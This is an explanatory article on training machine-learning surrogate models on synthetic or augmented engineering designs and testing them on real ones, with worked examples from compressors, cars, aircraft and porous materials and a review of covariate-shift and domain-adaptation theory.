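# Training on synthetic or augmented data and testing on real designs: realism, coverage and generalisation

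## What does it mean to train on generated designs?

In engineering design, synthetic data are training examples that a computer produces by sampling, simulation or a generative model. Engineers train machine-learning models on synthetic data because records of real designs are few and companies keep most of them private. The models then have to work on real designs, which can be quite unlike the synthetic ones.

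A centrifugal compressor, used in turbocharged engines and heat pumps, raises the pressure of a gas by flinging it outwards from a spinning wheel called the impeller. An engineer who wants a quick way to judge new compressors might list the dimensions that matter, set a range for each, have a computer draw a million combinations and simulate every one. The engineer then trains a machine-learning model to reproduce the simulation results for some of these designs and tests it on the rest. The model may score very well on this test and still predict poorly for a real compressor.

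*DATED* (Picard, Schiffmann and Ahmed, 2023), a set of guidelines for building synthetic design datasets, works through a case of this kind. It describes each compressor by 21 features, including the impeller's radius, the number of blades, the blade angles, the gas and the inlet temperature. The design vector is the list of these features in numerical form. It includes operating conditions as well as geometry, so one physical machine running at two speeds gives two design vectors. The design space is the set of all vectors that the chosen parameters and their ranges allow. Here, the impeller radius ranges from 5 to 250 millimetres and the blade count from 5 to 20.

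A label is whatever the model has to predict from the design vector. The compressors have three labels: whether the machine works under the given conditions, its efficiency, and the ratio by which it raises the pressure. The computing time needed to produce labels varies widely. The compressor simulation, which follows the average path of the gas through the machine, takes less than a second. Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DrivAerRim*, simulated how 904 wheel rims affect the drag of a car, and each rim took about 1,440 core-hours.

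Surrogate models are learned models that predict a design's performance, so that designers can avoid slow simulations and physical tests. Even a fairly quick simulation can be worth replacing, because an optimiser may call it many thousands of times. In *Combining Thermodynamics-based Model of the Centrifugal Compressors and Active Machine Learning*, Ghiasi, Pazzi and colleagues (2023) put a surrogate into an industrial design process and made the optimisation around 46% faster than with their in-house simulator.

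The surrogate learns from a training set, and the engineer measures its accuracy on a test set it has not seen. Usually both sets come from a random split of the same data, so the test set resembles the training set. A good score then shows that the model can handle more samples from the same generator, but not that it can handle a real compressor.

### Four ways of producing examples

The simplest method is uniform random sampling, which draws each parameter from its range with every value equally likely. Bagazinski, Alam and colleagues (2026) used it in *MiDShip* for 6,020 ship cargo holds with 120 parameters each. They state that these designs follow prescribed ranges and coupling rules, not the make-up of any actual fleet. Whether samples are uniform also depends on the scale. If a pressure can run from kilopascals to megapascals, nearly all samples drawn uniformly on a linear scale land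 in the megapascals, so an engineer who cares about low pressures has to sample on a logarithmic scale.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a fixed number of points evenly across each parameter's range. For a thousand samples, it cuts every range into a thousand equal slices and places the points so that each slice contains exactly one. A Sobol sequence achieves similar evenness by placing successive points with a deterministic rule, but the number of samples should normally be a power of two. *DrivAerNet++* (Elrefaie, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used an optimised Latin hypercube for its 8,000 simulated cars, which were made by stretching and bending a small number of original designs, called baseline designs, with 26 geometric parameters. *Dimensionless Group-Driven Ensemble Neural Networks for Robust Design Optimisation in Engineering* (Massoudi and Schiffmann, 2025) also used space-filling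 samples, to train surrogates of gas bearings. In both cases the samples are even only within the chosen ranges, and the sampling rules themselves use no information about which cars people drive or which bearings anybody makes.

Adding noise to known designs is a form of augmentation, which means making new training examples by altering real ones. Picard and colleagues found 14 real compressors in the literature and shifted their features by small random amounts, with a standard deviation of 1% of each feature's range. This produced two million variants, or roughly 140,000 per compressor. Such variants are limited by the designs they come from. Picard and colleagues mention a set of 300 ship hulls all derived from a single hull, from which a model can learn little about any other kind.

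The last method samples from a generative model, which learns from a collection of designs to produce similar new ones. The model often compresses each design into a short code, and an engineer gets new designs by drawing new codes and decoding them. This method requires enough existing designs to train the model.

*GenPFN* (Bagazinski, Picard and Ahmed, 2026) avoids that training step. Its generator picks a random point on the line between two designs that already meet the requirements and moves it in 100 small steps, each of which adds random noise. Whenever a pretrained classifier estimates that the design has less than a one-half chance of being acceptable, the step also moves the point in the direction that raises this chance. On ship sterns, 99.3% of the generated shapes could take the propeller, compared with 1.4% of randomly sampled ones.

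All four can easily produce large numbers of designs, but quantity alone isn't enough. LINKS, a public collection, contains 100 million mechanical linkages, yet most trace only arcs and circles, which have little practical use. *Synthics* (2026), a paper on physics-like synthetic datasets, makes the general point that the usefulness of synthetic data depends less on their volume than on how faithfully the generating distribution reflects real structure.

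### Why real designs are scarce

The obvious alternative is to train on real designs, but few are available. Picard and colleagues list a set of about 1,000 student sketches of milk frothers, one of 4,500 bicycles and one of some 1,600 aerofoils. Companies have larger collections but keep them private. Bagazinski and colleagues point out, in the case of cargo holds, that shipyards and design firms generally don't share their structural drawings. Even a single firm's archive may be too small for some learning tasks. Academic groups seem not much more open. According to *EngiBench* (2025), a library of design problems for machine-learning research, most existing datasets in the field remain unshared.

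Labelling designs with their performance also takes work. ShapeNet, a large public library of 3D shapes, includes 4,043 aeroplanes but no performance figures for them, so a researcher who wants to predict drag must first run simulations. Physical measurements are more expensive, because a wind-tunnel test needs a prototype and a laboratory flow experiment needs a purpose-built rig and people who know how to run it. According to the GenPFN paper by Bagazinski and colleagues, an engineering project usually starts with 10 to 1,000 evaluated designs.

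Real designs are also an unrepresentative sample of possible designs. Engineers build designs they expect to perform well, usually by refining earlier products, so real designs cluster in a few parts of the design space.

### Where synthetic and real data differ

A model can fail on real designs for three separate reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The distribution of inputs, p(x), may change between training and use while the distribution of correct answers for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labelled a cat, but the training data contained nothing like it. An input that the training distribution produces rarely or never is called out-of-distribution.

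The compressor study is an unusually clean case of covariate shift. Picard and colleagues labelled the real and synthetic compressors with the same simulation, so the two sets can differ only in which design vectors they contain. For the same reason, the results cannot show whether the simulation is accurate for real compressors.

A simulator's results can also differ from reality, so that the same input has two different answers. Simulations use simplified physics, idealised boundary conditions and a finite grid. *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark for models that learn from geometric data, includes an example from materials science. In its "fidelity shift", quantum-mechanical calculations of different accuracy assign different electronic properties to the same set of materials.

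In *RealPDEBench*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the gap between simulation and measurement affects machine-learning models. They ran laboratory experiments on water flows and a flame, and simulated the same systems with matching physical parameters. They trained each model once on simulated data and once on measured data, then tested both versions on measurements. Training on measurements lowered the relative error by 9.39% to 78.91%, depending on the model and the system. The models take a recorded flow as input and predict how it continues. The recordings contain camera noise that the simulations lack, so part of this improvement reflects covariate shift rather than wrong answers in the simulated data.

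The disagreement can also be small. In *DrivAerStar* (2025), another car dataset, simulated drag differs from wind-tunnel drag by 1.04% on average across three body shapes, and the largest discrepancy is below 1.8%. Errors this small can still matter when designs are similar. Xia and colleagues note that two rims may differ by only a few drag counts, where one count is a difference of 0.001 in the drag coefficient. On a car with a drag coefficient of 0.3, an error of 1.04% is about three counts. A surrogate could therefore reproduce the simulations perfectly and still rank two rims in the wrong order, unless the simulation error is the same for both.

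Finally, the design vector may leave out a variable that affects performance. Picard and colleagues fixed the surface roughness at 12 micrometres for every compressor. Their surrogate therefore has to predict the same efficiency for any two compressors that match on all 21 features of the design vector, even if their surface finishes differ.

Cars have many more such details. Liu, Zhang and colleagues at the carmaker BYD warn in *HGPTrans* (2026) that small changes to mirrors, front deflectors, underbody channels or wheel arches can markedly change the drag. Yet Xia and colleagues observe that most public datasets describe a wheel by little more than its width, its diameter and how closed the rim is. Leaving out whole components is worse. Elrefaie and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding wheels, mirrors and a detailed underbody raised drag by about 142% in simulation and 120% in the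 wind tunnel. The gap between these figures also shows how far simulation and measurement can differ on the effect of a single change.

Real data can also lack features that simulated data has. Simulated flows include the pressure at every point, but the laboratory method used for the flow experiments in RealPDEBench records only velocity. In *Sim+Real*, Rautela, Scheinker and colleagues (2026) therefore had to choose a model that accepts both kinds of record.

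A missing feature is easy to mistake for a faulty simulator, since in both cases identical design vectors have different labels. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of such shifts in the relationship between features and labels in tabular data, which includes design vectors, to missing variables and hidden confounders. Adding a column for roughness fixes the problem if roughness is the missing feature, while a faulty simulator requires a better simulation. More samples from the same generator fix neither problem, although they can help against covariate shift if they are close to the real designs.

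### Realism and coverage

One aim in choosing where to place the samples is realism, which is how closely a dataset resembles real designs. Picard and colleagues distinguish two senses of it. The first is statistical and requires the dataset to reproduce real frequencies, so if nine in ten real compressors have small impellers, about nine in ten synthetic ones should too. The second is proximity, which only requires the samples to lie close to real designs, and how often each kind appears matters less.

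Coverage is how much of a target region has training samples nearby. The choice of target matters a good deal. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023), a paper on how to judge generative models for design, describes a simple version that takes every design in the original dataset and finds the distance to the nearest generated one. If the original dataset consists of real designs, this is coverage of real designs, and it fits well enough with realism. Many engineers mean coverage of the whole design space, because they want a model that still works when somebody proposes a compressor unlike any on the market. (Both words have several competing formulas.)

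Coverage of the whole space is the kind of coverage that conflicts with realism when the number of samples is fixed. Suppose the engineer with a million uniform samples moves 300,000 of them to the neighbourhoods of the 14 known compressors. The model then trains on far more designs like those, but the density of samples everywhere else falls by 30%. Generators differ in a similar way. In tests by Bagazinski and colleagues, GenPFN's designs were closer to the reference designs than those of a variational autoencoder, a common type of generative model, but the autoencoder's designs were more varied and covered more of the design space.

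An engineer whose simulation takes under a second can ease the conflict between sampling near known designs and sampling elsewhere by running more simulations. When each label takes 1,440 core-hours, every sample near a known design means one fewer elsewhere.

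## Why are generated samples scarce where real designs lie?

Real designs have to satisfy restrictions on many parameters at once. Some of these restrictions are physical, while others come from rules, earlier products or habit. Together they leave only a tiny part of the design space, so a sampler that spreads its points evenly over the whole space places few or none in that part.

### Limits, standards and older designs

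Engineers usually improve a design until a limit stops them, so finished designs tend to lie at a limit. For example, a longer airliner wing produces less drag for the same lift and so saves fuel, but airports lay out their taxiways and parking stands for aircraft up to a certain wingspan. According to AEROREPORT's *More efficient flight with folding wings*, the first Boeing 777s had a span of just under 61 metres, and the later 777-300ER, at 64.8 metres, only just qualifies for airport category Code E. In slides on airport compatibility, Boeing (2016) gives the newer 777X a span of 71.8 metres in flight. Its wing tips fold on the ground, reducing the span to the same 64.8 metres.

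Aerodynamics alone would lead to different wingspans. Chatterji, Sridhar and Palopo (2025), in *Transonic Truss-Braced Wing Airplane Characteristics for Airport Operations*, examine a NASA concept for an airliner with struts supporting very long, thin wings. They cite a study in which the benefit of lengthening such wings faded only beyond about 170 feet. US airport rules separate two groups of aircraft at a wingspan of 118 feet, and the concept's 155-foot wing would have to fold to get below that threshold. Most of the 77 major US airports in their analysis could handle the unfolded wing, but the threshold still gives manufacturers a reason to keep wingspans just below it.

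New designs also inherit features from old ones. Boeing's 707, which went into production in 1958, had a fuselage 376 centimetres wide. The 727, 737 and 757 have the same width, and Boeing still makes the 737. Other airliners with six seats in a row have had fuselages from 366 to 420 centimetres wide, so a sampler that drew widths evenly from this range would put only about 4% of its samples within a centimetre of Boeing's width. Older products can also restrict newer ones indirectly. Boeing (2017) recalls offering a folding wing on the original 777-200 so that the aircraft could use gates designed for the DC-10, an earlier and smaller airliner.

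### Materials that nobody can make

A computer can easily assemble many designs that cannot be manufactured. Metal–organic frameworks (MOFs) are porous crystals in which organic molecules, called linkers, join metal atoms or clusters. Moosavi, Nandy and colleagues counted over 90,000 synthesised MOFs and more than 500,000 predicted ones in *Understanding the diversity of the metal-organic framework ecosystem* (2020).

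*Predicting the Thermodynamic Limits of Metal–Organic Framework Metastability* (Dallmann, Saha and Rosen, 2026) compares the energy above hull of 16,882 synthesised metal–organic frameworks (MOFs) and 3,491 hypothetical ones. This is the energy per atom that a material would release by turning into the most stable combination of substances with the same overall composition, so a higher value means a stronger tendency to decompose. The median was 0.21 electronvolts per atom for synthesised MOFs and 0.29 for hypothetical ones.

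Dallmann and colleagues then used an energy of 0.353 electronvolts per atom, which 95% of synthesised MOFs stay below, as a rough test of whether chemists could make a material. Only 2% of the structures in two databases of variants on known frameworks exceed it, compared with 38% to 53% in three databases built by programs that combined parts more freely. Of the structures produced by MOFDiff, a generative model, 40% exceed it, probably because its training data came from one of these freer databases. The test isn't conclusive, since by construction 5% of synthesised MOFs fail it. The group also found six supposedly hypothetical MOFs that chemists had in fact made, and all of them pass, though this is a small sample.

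The two populations also differ in their geometry and chemistry. Moosavi and colleagues found that real MOFs mostly have small pores, while those in one large hypothetical database mostly have medium pores and those in another, ToBaCCo, mostly have large ones. Researchers had built ToBaCCo to correct the mix of topologies (the patterns in which the parts connect) in the first large hypothetical collection, which was unrepresentative according to the review *From computational high-throughput screenings to the lab*.

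The gap is more serious for metals. The hypothetical databases that Moosavi and colleagues examined contain only 18 distinct metal building units in total, far less variety than synthesised MOFs have. Chemists can list possible linkers in advance, but they typically learn which cluster a metal will form only after making the material. A program can't generate a MOF whose metal unit is missing from its parts list, however many samples it draws, so real MOFs with such units lie outside the support of the generated data.

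### Habit

Synthesised materials also aren't an even sample of the materials that could be made. The review *Artificial Intelligence Paradigms for Next-Generation Metal–Organic Framework Research* describes experimental databases as skewed towards materials that are easy to synthesise. Researchers choose some materials for reasons even weaker than ease of synthesis.

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied metal oxides that chemists grow around organic molecules called amines. Of the 415 amines in 5,010 published structures, the most popular 17% appear in 79% of the structures. To test whether popular amines work better, the group chose 55 readily available amines with similar prices and ran about ten randomly generated recipes with each. At least one recipe gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular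 amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that popular amines are popular because they work. The chemists' own notebooks showed a similar habit, as nearly all of 557 earlier reactions were run at about pH 8, the value in the first published report. They describe this as following the crowd in *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*.

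Researchers also favour round numbers. Pan, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *DiffSyn*, trained a generative model on 23,961 published recipes for zeolites, another family of porous crystals. They note that researchers tend to report 150°C instead of, say, 153°C, which gives the data sharp peaks. In another collection of zeolite recipes, *Linking synthesis and structure descriptors from a large collection of synthetic records*, the most frequent low temperatures are ambient, 60°C and 100°C. Rounding affects statistical realism much more than proximity, since a sample at 153°C is still very close to a real recipe at 150°C.

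### How small the region is

Even mild restrictions on individual parameters can have a severe combined effect, because the fractions of the ranges that remain multiply. If real designs span a fraction s₁ of the first parameter's range, s₂ of the second's and so on, the box that contains them fills s₁ × s₂ × … × s_d of a design space with d parameters. If they span 20% of every range, the box fills 0.2^d of the space and should contain the same share of uniform samples.

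| Parameters (d) | Share of the space in the cluster | Expected samples in the cluster, out of one million | Share of the space within 5% of a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 40,000 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 320 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 65% |

An expected number of 0.1 means roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting any sample in the cluster. The engineer would need to generate about ten million samples to get one there on average.

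Latin hypercube sampling doesn't solve this. It guarantees that 200,000 of the million samples have a realistic value for any given parameter, but the expected number with realistic values for all ten is still 0.1. A million points are few in ten dimensions, where a regular grid of that size would have only about four values per parameter. Picard and colleagues make a similar calculation for 13 features, where even three values per feature require more than 1.5 million points.

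Real clusters are less regular than boxes, which changes how many samples they contain. If seven of the ten parameters vary freely and only three have a 20% span, the cluster contains about 8,000 of the million samples. If there are 14 separate clusters, each with a 20% span in all ten parameters, together they contain about 1.4 samples. Links between parameters make the region smaller. For example, two dimensions might each cover their full range in real designs but always match to within 5% of that range. Such designs fill less than 10% of the square of possible pairs, even though a separate plot of each dimension would show no clustering.

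Real designs are rare among generated samples because they combine a long wing with a particular fuselage width, a particular engine size and suitable values of everything else. Their position near the edge of the design space does not explain the shortage, because most uniform samples lie there too, as the last column of the table shows. In a ten-dimensional cube, the region at least 5% of the range away from every face has a volume of 0.9^10, or about 35% of the total, and the other 65% lies near a face. Even one particular limit is easy to reach, since about 50,000 of a million samples have a wingspan in the top 5% of its range.

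### Even designs, uneven performance

Samples that cover the design space evenly can still cover the range of performance very unevenly. For example, suppose an artificial design has ten parameters, each between 0 and 1, and its performance score is their average. Of a million uniform samples, about 72% score between 0.4 and 0.6. Only about 280 score above 0.8, and the expected number above 0.9 is 0.3. This is because many combinations of parameters give a score near 0.5, while a score near 1 requires every parameter to be high.

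Flat regions, where performance hardly changes with the parameters, have a similar effect because many different designs there give nearly the same result. Where performance changes steeply, a few samples have to represent a wide range of results. As a result, 100 million linkages can trace mostly arcs and circles, and a large random set of compressors can consist mainly of machines that don't work.

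The unevenness matters because engineers select high-performing designs, which are often the rarest in the samples. They can choose training samples for variety in performance instead, but only if they first label a larger pool or can predict the labels. Picard and colleagues describe a compromise in which a selection algorithm picks a varied subset using the weighted combination (1 − w)L₁ + wL₂, where L₁ is a table of the samples' similarity in design and L₂ is a table of their similarity in performance. The weight w sets the balance, from design alone at w = 0 to performance alone at w = 1.

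### When distant samples are enough

A surrogate can still work with few samples near the real designs if performance changes smoothly and depends on only a few parameters, because it can then learn from samples that look quite unlike any real design. If only two of the ten parameters matter, for example, 40,000 of the million samples are informative because they resemble the real designs in those two, whatever their other eight values are.

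Uniform samples are as dense inside the cluster as elsewhere, and few fall there only because the cluster is small. A surrogate that is accurate over most of the space should therefore be accurate for real designs too, unless they lie where performance is unusually hard to predict. That is quite likely for designs very close to a limit, because performance may change abruptly just beyond it. An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because even if the engineer holds out 200,000 of the samples, the expected number from the ten-dimensional cluster is 0.02.

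Some properties of MOFs fit the optimistic case. Moosavi and colleagues could predict how much methane or carbon dioxide a MOF takes up at high pressure from its pore geometry alone, with an average relative error below 5%. For carbon dioxide at low pressure, they also needed the MOF's chemistry. They add that more data is needed when more characteristics affect a property, and that their way of choosing varied samples relies on properties changing gradually with structure. It would treat two MOFs as similar even if a slight structural difference gave them very different properties.

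Models can also cope with unfamiliar materials. Pan and colleagues tested theirs on combinations in which both the zeolite and the organic molecule used to form it were new, and the distance between generated and published recipes rose only from 0.42 to 0.45. But the new recipes came from the same literature and reflected the same habits, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would handle unusual recipes. Dallmann and colleagues tried a pretrained model on MOFs that differed from those in its training data, and it predicted their energy with an average error of only 0.006 electronvolts per atom. On inorganic solids the error was 0.468, several times the gap between typical synthesised and hypothetical MOFs. Unfamiliarity may not fully explain the larger error, because the training data included similar solids under a different prediction task.

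In other experiments, the location of the samples clearly mattered. Moosavi and colleagues trained models on three sets of equal size: synthesised MOFs, hypothetical MOFs and a varied selection from both. Models trained on one database did poorly on the other, while models trained on the varied selection did relatively well on both. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a reaction would give a good crystal. The best classifier trained on 370 random reactions was right 79% of the time, against 69% for the best one trained on 467 reactions chosen by chemists. Both training sets used the same amines, so the difference came from the reaction conditions. However, the test reactions were also random, which favoured the random training set. The result shows that a model trained on clustered designs can do badly elsewhere, but it doesn't show that random data would be better for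 the reactions chemists normally run.

The argument from few parameters also requires the engineer to know which parameters matter, and synthetic data can be misleading about this. An earlier study of a database of hypothetical MOFs concluded that metal chemistry was unimportant for carbon dioxide uptake. Moosavi and colleagues point out that this database used only four metal building units, so it could hardly show the effect of changing the metal. Among synthesised MOFs, metal chemistry was the most important factor at low pressure.

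## What can theory guarantee when coverage is thin or missing?

A million uniform samples may include a few hundred that resemble real designs, or none. If there are a few hundred, the error on real designs still falls as the number of samples grows, though perhaps slowly. If real designs lie outside the training support, a good score on synthetic data guarantees nothing about them without further assumptions. The most useful assumption is that neither the labels nor the model's predictions change abruptly between similar designs. Most of the theorems assume covariate shift, where the inputs are distributed differently but their relationship to the labels stays the same, so they don't cover a faulty simulator or a missing feature.

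### What a million samples are worth

The density ratio compares how common a design is in reality with how common it is in training:

w(x) = p_real(x) / p_train(x)

When the ratio w(x) is 100, designs like x are 100 times as common among real designs as among training samples. If the training support includes all real designs, w averages 1 over the training distribution.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the average efficiency of real compressors but has labels only for synthetic ones. Weighting each sample by w(x) corrects the mix, but it also makes the average less certain, because a few samples with large weights dominate it. If the labels contain independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². For an ordinary average of N real designs it would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives N = (Σw)² / Σw², which for large n approaches the effective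 sample size:

n_eff = n / E_train[w²]

Here E_train means the average over the training distribution.

Suppose that real designs fill a region holding a share m of the training samples, and that real designs and training samples have the same distribution within it. The ratio w is then 1/m inside the region and 0 outside it. The average of w² is m × (1/m)² = 1/m, so n_eff = n × m, which is the number of training samples in the region. For the five-parameter cluster described earlier, m is 0.00032, so a million uniform samples have an effective size of 320.

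It is also the best case for a region of that share. If half of the real designs lie in a tenth of the region, the average of w² rises to about 2.8/m and the effective size falls to about 115.

The same quantity appears in guarantees for learned models. In *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022) study a simple method that predicts by averaging the labels of nearby samples. They show that if the density ratio never exceeds b, training on n synthetic samples gives an error bound like that for training on n/b real designs. Any labelled real designs in the training set count in full. In the five-parameter example, b is 1/m = 3,125, so one real design counts as much as 3,125 uniform samples in this bound.

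Accuracy falls by less than the effective sample size does. If performance is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance in the design space, then with k parameters the bound on the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n_eff^(−2/(2+k)). For five parameters the exponent is −2/7, so reducing a million samples to 320 raises the bound about tenfold. The typical error would be roughly three times that of a model trained on a million real designs.

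According to *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024), methods that average nearby samples become unreliable for inputs in thinly covered regions, while parametric methods, which fit one formula to all the data, may suffer less. This fits the case where performance depends smoothly on a few parameters and distant samples are informative, but the formula must also be roughly right for real designs.

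### How much training data lies near each real design

The effective sample size compares synthetic data with an equally large set of real designs, which hardly any engineer has. It's often more useful to ask how much training data lies close to each real design. Pathak and colleagues measure this with the ball B(x, h), the set of all design vectors within a distance h of x. Their measure is the average, over real designs x, of one divided by the training probability of the ball:

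ρ_h = E_real[1 / P_train(B(x, h))]

A large value means that real designs have little training data around them. For the averaging method and a Lipschitz performance function, they prove that

mean squared error on real designs ≤ c × [L²h² + (M² + σ²) × ρ_h / n]

where L is the most that performance can change per unit of distance, M is its largest absolute value, σ² bounds the variance of the label noise and c is a constant. The first term is the error from averaging over designs that are up to h away. The second comes from having few samples to average. A larger ball increases the first and reduces the second, so the best h is a compromise. Noise-free simulation labels don't remove the second term, because it also covers the risk that the ball contains no samples at all.

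This bound explains why uniform sampling can work better than you would expect from an effective size of 320. Uniform samples are equally dense everywhere, so ρ_h and the bound are about the same whether the test set is a cluster of real designs or is itself uniform.

The main exception is at the edge of the design space, where part of the ball lies outside. Suppose there are five parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the ball is approximated by a cube that extends 0.05 from its centre in each direction. Of a million uniform samples, on average about ten fall in a cube well inside the space, five in one centred on a face and 0.3 in one centred on a corner. Real designs often lie at the limits of their parameters, so ending the sampling ranges exactly at those limits leaves the most important designs with the fewest nearby samples. Extending the ranges slightly avoids this.

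More parameters make the compromise much worse. With ten parameters, a cube must extend about 0.16 from its centre in each direction to contain ten of the million samples. That makes it wider than a cluster that spans 20% of each range, so the method can barely distinguish one real design from another.

### Ratios that become infinite

The density ratio may not exist for a real design, even when many samples are close to it. For example, a sampler that draws fuselage widths from a continuous range has zero probability of drawing exactly Boeing's 376 centimetres, so the ratio doesn't exist for aircraft with that width, although many samples may be within a millimetre of it.

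Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) deal with such cases in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*. Their transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C satisfies

P_train(B(x, r)) ≥ C × r^γ × P_real(B(x, r))

for essentially every real design x and every radius r, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. The exponent describes how quickly training data run out, relative to real designs, as the ball around a real design shrinks. A value of 0 is the easiest case.

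| Position of real designs | Density ratio | Transfer exponent γ |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over a region holding a share m of uniform samples | At most 1/m | 0 |
| Evenly spread along a line on which the training density falls to zero at one point, as distance^κ | Unlimited | κ |
| Five independent parameters, where the training samples have ten | Does not exist | 5 |
| Partly outside the training support | Does not exist | Infinite |

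Each dimension that is fixed in real designs, or determined exactly by other dimensions, adds 1 to γ. The measure also depends on which data is used for training and which for testing. A model trained on samples from a whole cube can learn about a flat slice through it, but a model trained only on samples from the slice learns little about the rest of the cube.

Kpotufe and Martinet derive error rates for classifiers, such as a model that predicts whether a compressor works. Suppose the probability of each label is a Lipschitz function of the design, and real designs are spread fairly evenly over d dimensions. Then n training samples are about as useful as n^((2+d)/(2+d+γ)) labelled real designs, ignoring constants, where γ measures how thinly the training samples cover the real designs. If real designs vary in five independent ways inside a ten-parameter space, d and γ are both 5, and a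 million training samples are as useful as about 10^(6×7/12) ≈ 3,200 real designs. In the worst case, no learning method can improve on this rate, even if it knows both distributions exactly, so a large collection of unlabelled real designs would not improve it either.

The worst-covered real design determines the transfer exponent, which can make it too pessimistic. Pathak and colleagues instead use a measure that averages over all real designs. In one of their examples, real designs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the training density is proportional to x^κ, so training samples become rare near 0. For κ = 2 and a Lipschitz function, the transfer exponent gives an error bound of order n^(−2/5), while the averaged measure gives n^(−1/2). At a million samples, these rates differ by a factor of about four.

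Both measures become infinite if the inputs have no upper limit. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) removes this restriction with a "transfer function", the average of p_train(x)^(−γ) over real inputs, where γ is a free number and not the transfer exponent. The function stays finite up to some critical value of γ. If that value is above 2/7, thin coverage worsens only the constant in the error bound for a Lipschitz function of five parameters, not the rate. The theory excludes some common cases, including normal distributions and training densities that fall gradually to zero at a point. Most design parameters have fixed ranges, so the older measures usually suffice.

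### Similar datasets can still mislead

An older line of theory doesn't require the labels to stay the same. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) bound a classifier's error on real data by the sum of three quantities:

real error ≤ synthetic error + ½ × divergence + λ

Any two classifiers from the chosen class disagree on some fraction of synthetic inputs and some fraction of real ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of synthetic and real error that any single classifier in the class achieves. For example, if the synthetic error is 2%, the largest difference is 15 percentage points and λ is 3%, then the real error is at most 20%.

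An engineer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from real ones, which is also a general way to measure realism. But λ depends on the labels of real designs, which are missing.

The bound can also be useless when learning is possible. Kpotufe and Martinet give an example in which training inputs are spread through a cube and real inputs lie on a flat slice through it. For linear classifiers, the divergence is so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing, yet the transfer exponent is only 1.

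A small divergence between synthetic and real designs doesn't guarantee generalisation either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that can be adapted to impellers. Suppose every synthetic impeller has a radius that is an odd number of millimetres and none of them works, while every real impeller has an even radius and all of them work. Covariate shift holds, because no radius has two different labels. The divergence is also small for classifiers that can only place a single threshold on the radius, because they can barely separate the two sets. But the best such classifier for the synthetic impellers rejects every impeller, so it is wrong about all the real ones.

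The missing condition is a small λ, because no single threshold does well on both sets. The paper proves that covariate shift combined with either a small divergence or a small λ alone does not guarantee success. In each case, for any learning method, there is a labelling for which the method has at least a 50% chance of getting an error of 50% or more on real designs. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough.

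The same paper shows that weighting samples by how much they resemble real inputs can help greatly or do great harm. In one example, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, real inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, and every design works except those between 0.7 and 0.9. For a classifier that accepts every design below a threshold, a threshold of 0.7 gives the fewest training errors but rejects all the real designs. Weighting moves the threshold to 1, which removes all the errors on real designs. But if the real designs actually fail and the training labels wrongly mark them as working, weighting turns a classifier that is perfect on real designs into one that is always wrong on them. Weighting therefore relies heavily on the simulator being right near real designs.

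Another remedy, domain-adversarial learning, trains a model on features that are useful for the task but do not reveal whether an input is synthetic or real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, points out that making synthetic and real inputs look alike cannot create labels where the training data contain no information. Doing so can also discard information that the task needs.

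The problem may remain hard even under favourable conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a result by Ben-David and Urner for cases where the divergence is zero, some classifier in the class makes no errors on real data, and the training distribution gives suitable regions at least half the probability they have in the real distribution. Even then, the complexity of the class doesn't limit how many samples a learner needs.

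### When synthetic training provably works

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) apply this kind of theory to synthetic data in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* They assume covariate shift and bound the excess error of binary classifiers, meaning error beyond that of the best possible classifier. Even the best classifier may make mistakes if the labels are partly random.

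When training and real inputs have the same distribution, the bound on the excess error is proportional to √(ε + C/√n), where ε measures how far the best model in the class is from the truth, and C depends on the complexity of the class and the desired confidence. If ε is zero, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4).

The same rate applies to real data if the density ratio has a maximum b, but the bound is multiplied by √b, or about 56 when b is 3,125. This penalty is crude, since dividing n by 3,125 in the original bound would multiply it by only about 7.5. If the ratio has no maximum but the average of w² is finite, the guarantee still holds at a slower rate, n^(−1/8). The effective sample size is above zero under the same condition.

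These guarantees require the training distribution to give some probability to every set of inputs that has nonzero probability in the real distribution. Odunlami and colleagues argue that this condition can easily fail. For instance, variational autoencoders generate outputs from short codes, so their outputs probably lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the real data. It is less clear whether diffusion models, which produce outputs by gradually removing noise, meet the condition, and nobody can verify the condition for realistic data.

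The guarantee no longer holds when the condition fails. Suppose that 30% of real designs lie where the synthetic distribution has zero probability. A flexible enough class of models then contains a classifier that is almost perfect on synthetic data and on the other 70% of real designs, but wrong about nearly all of that 30%. If the synthetic distribution misses all the real designs, the class contains a classifier with almost no synthetic error and almost 100% real error. These figures assume that perfect classification is possible. More synthetic data cannot rule out such a classifier, because it differs from the best one only where synthetic data never fall.

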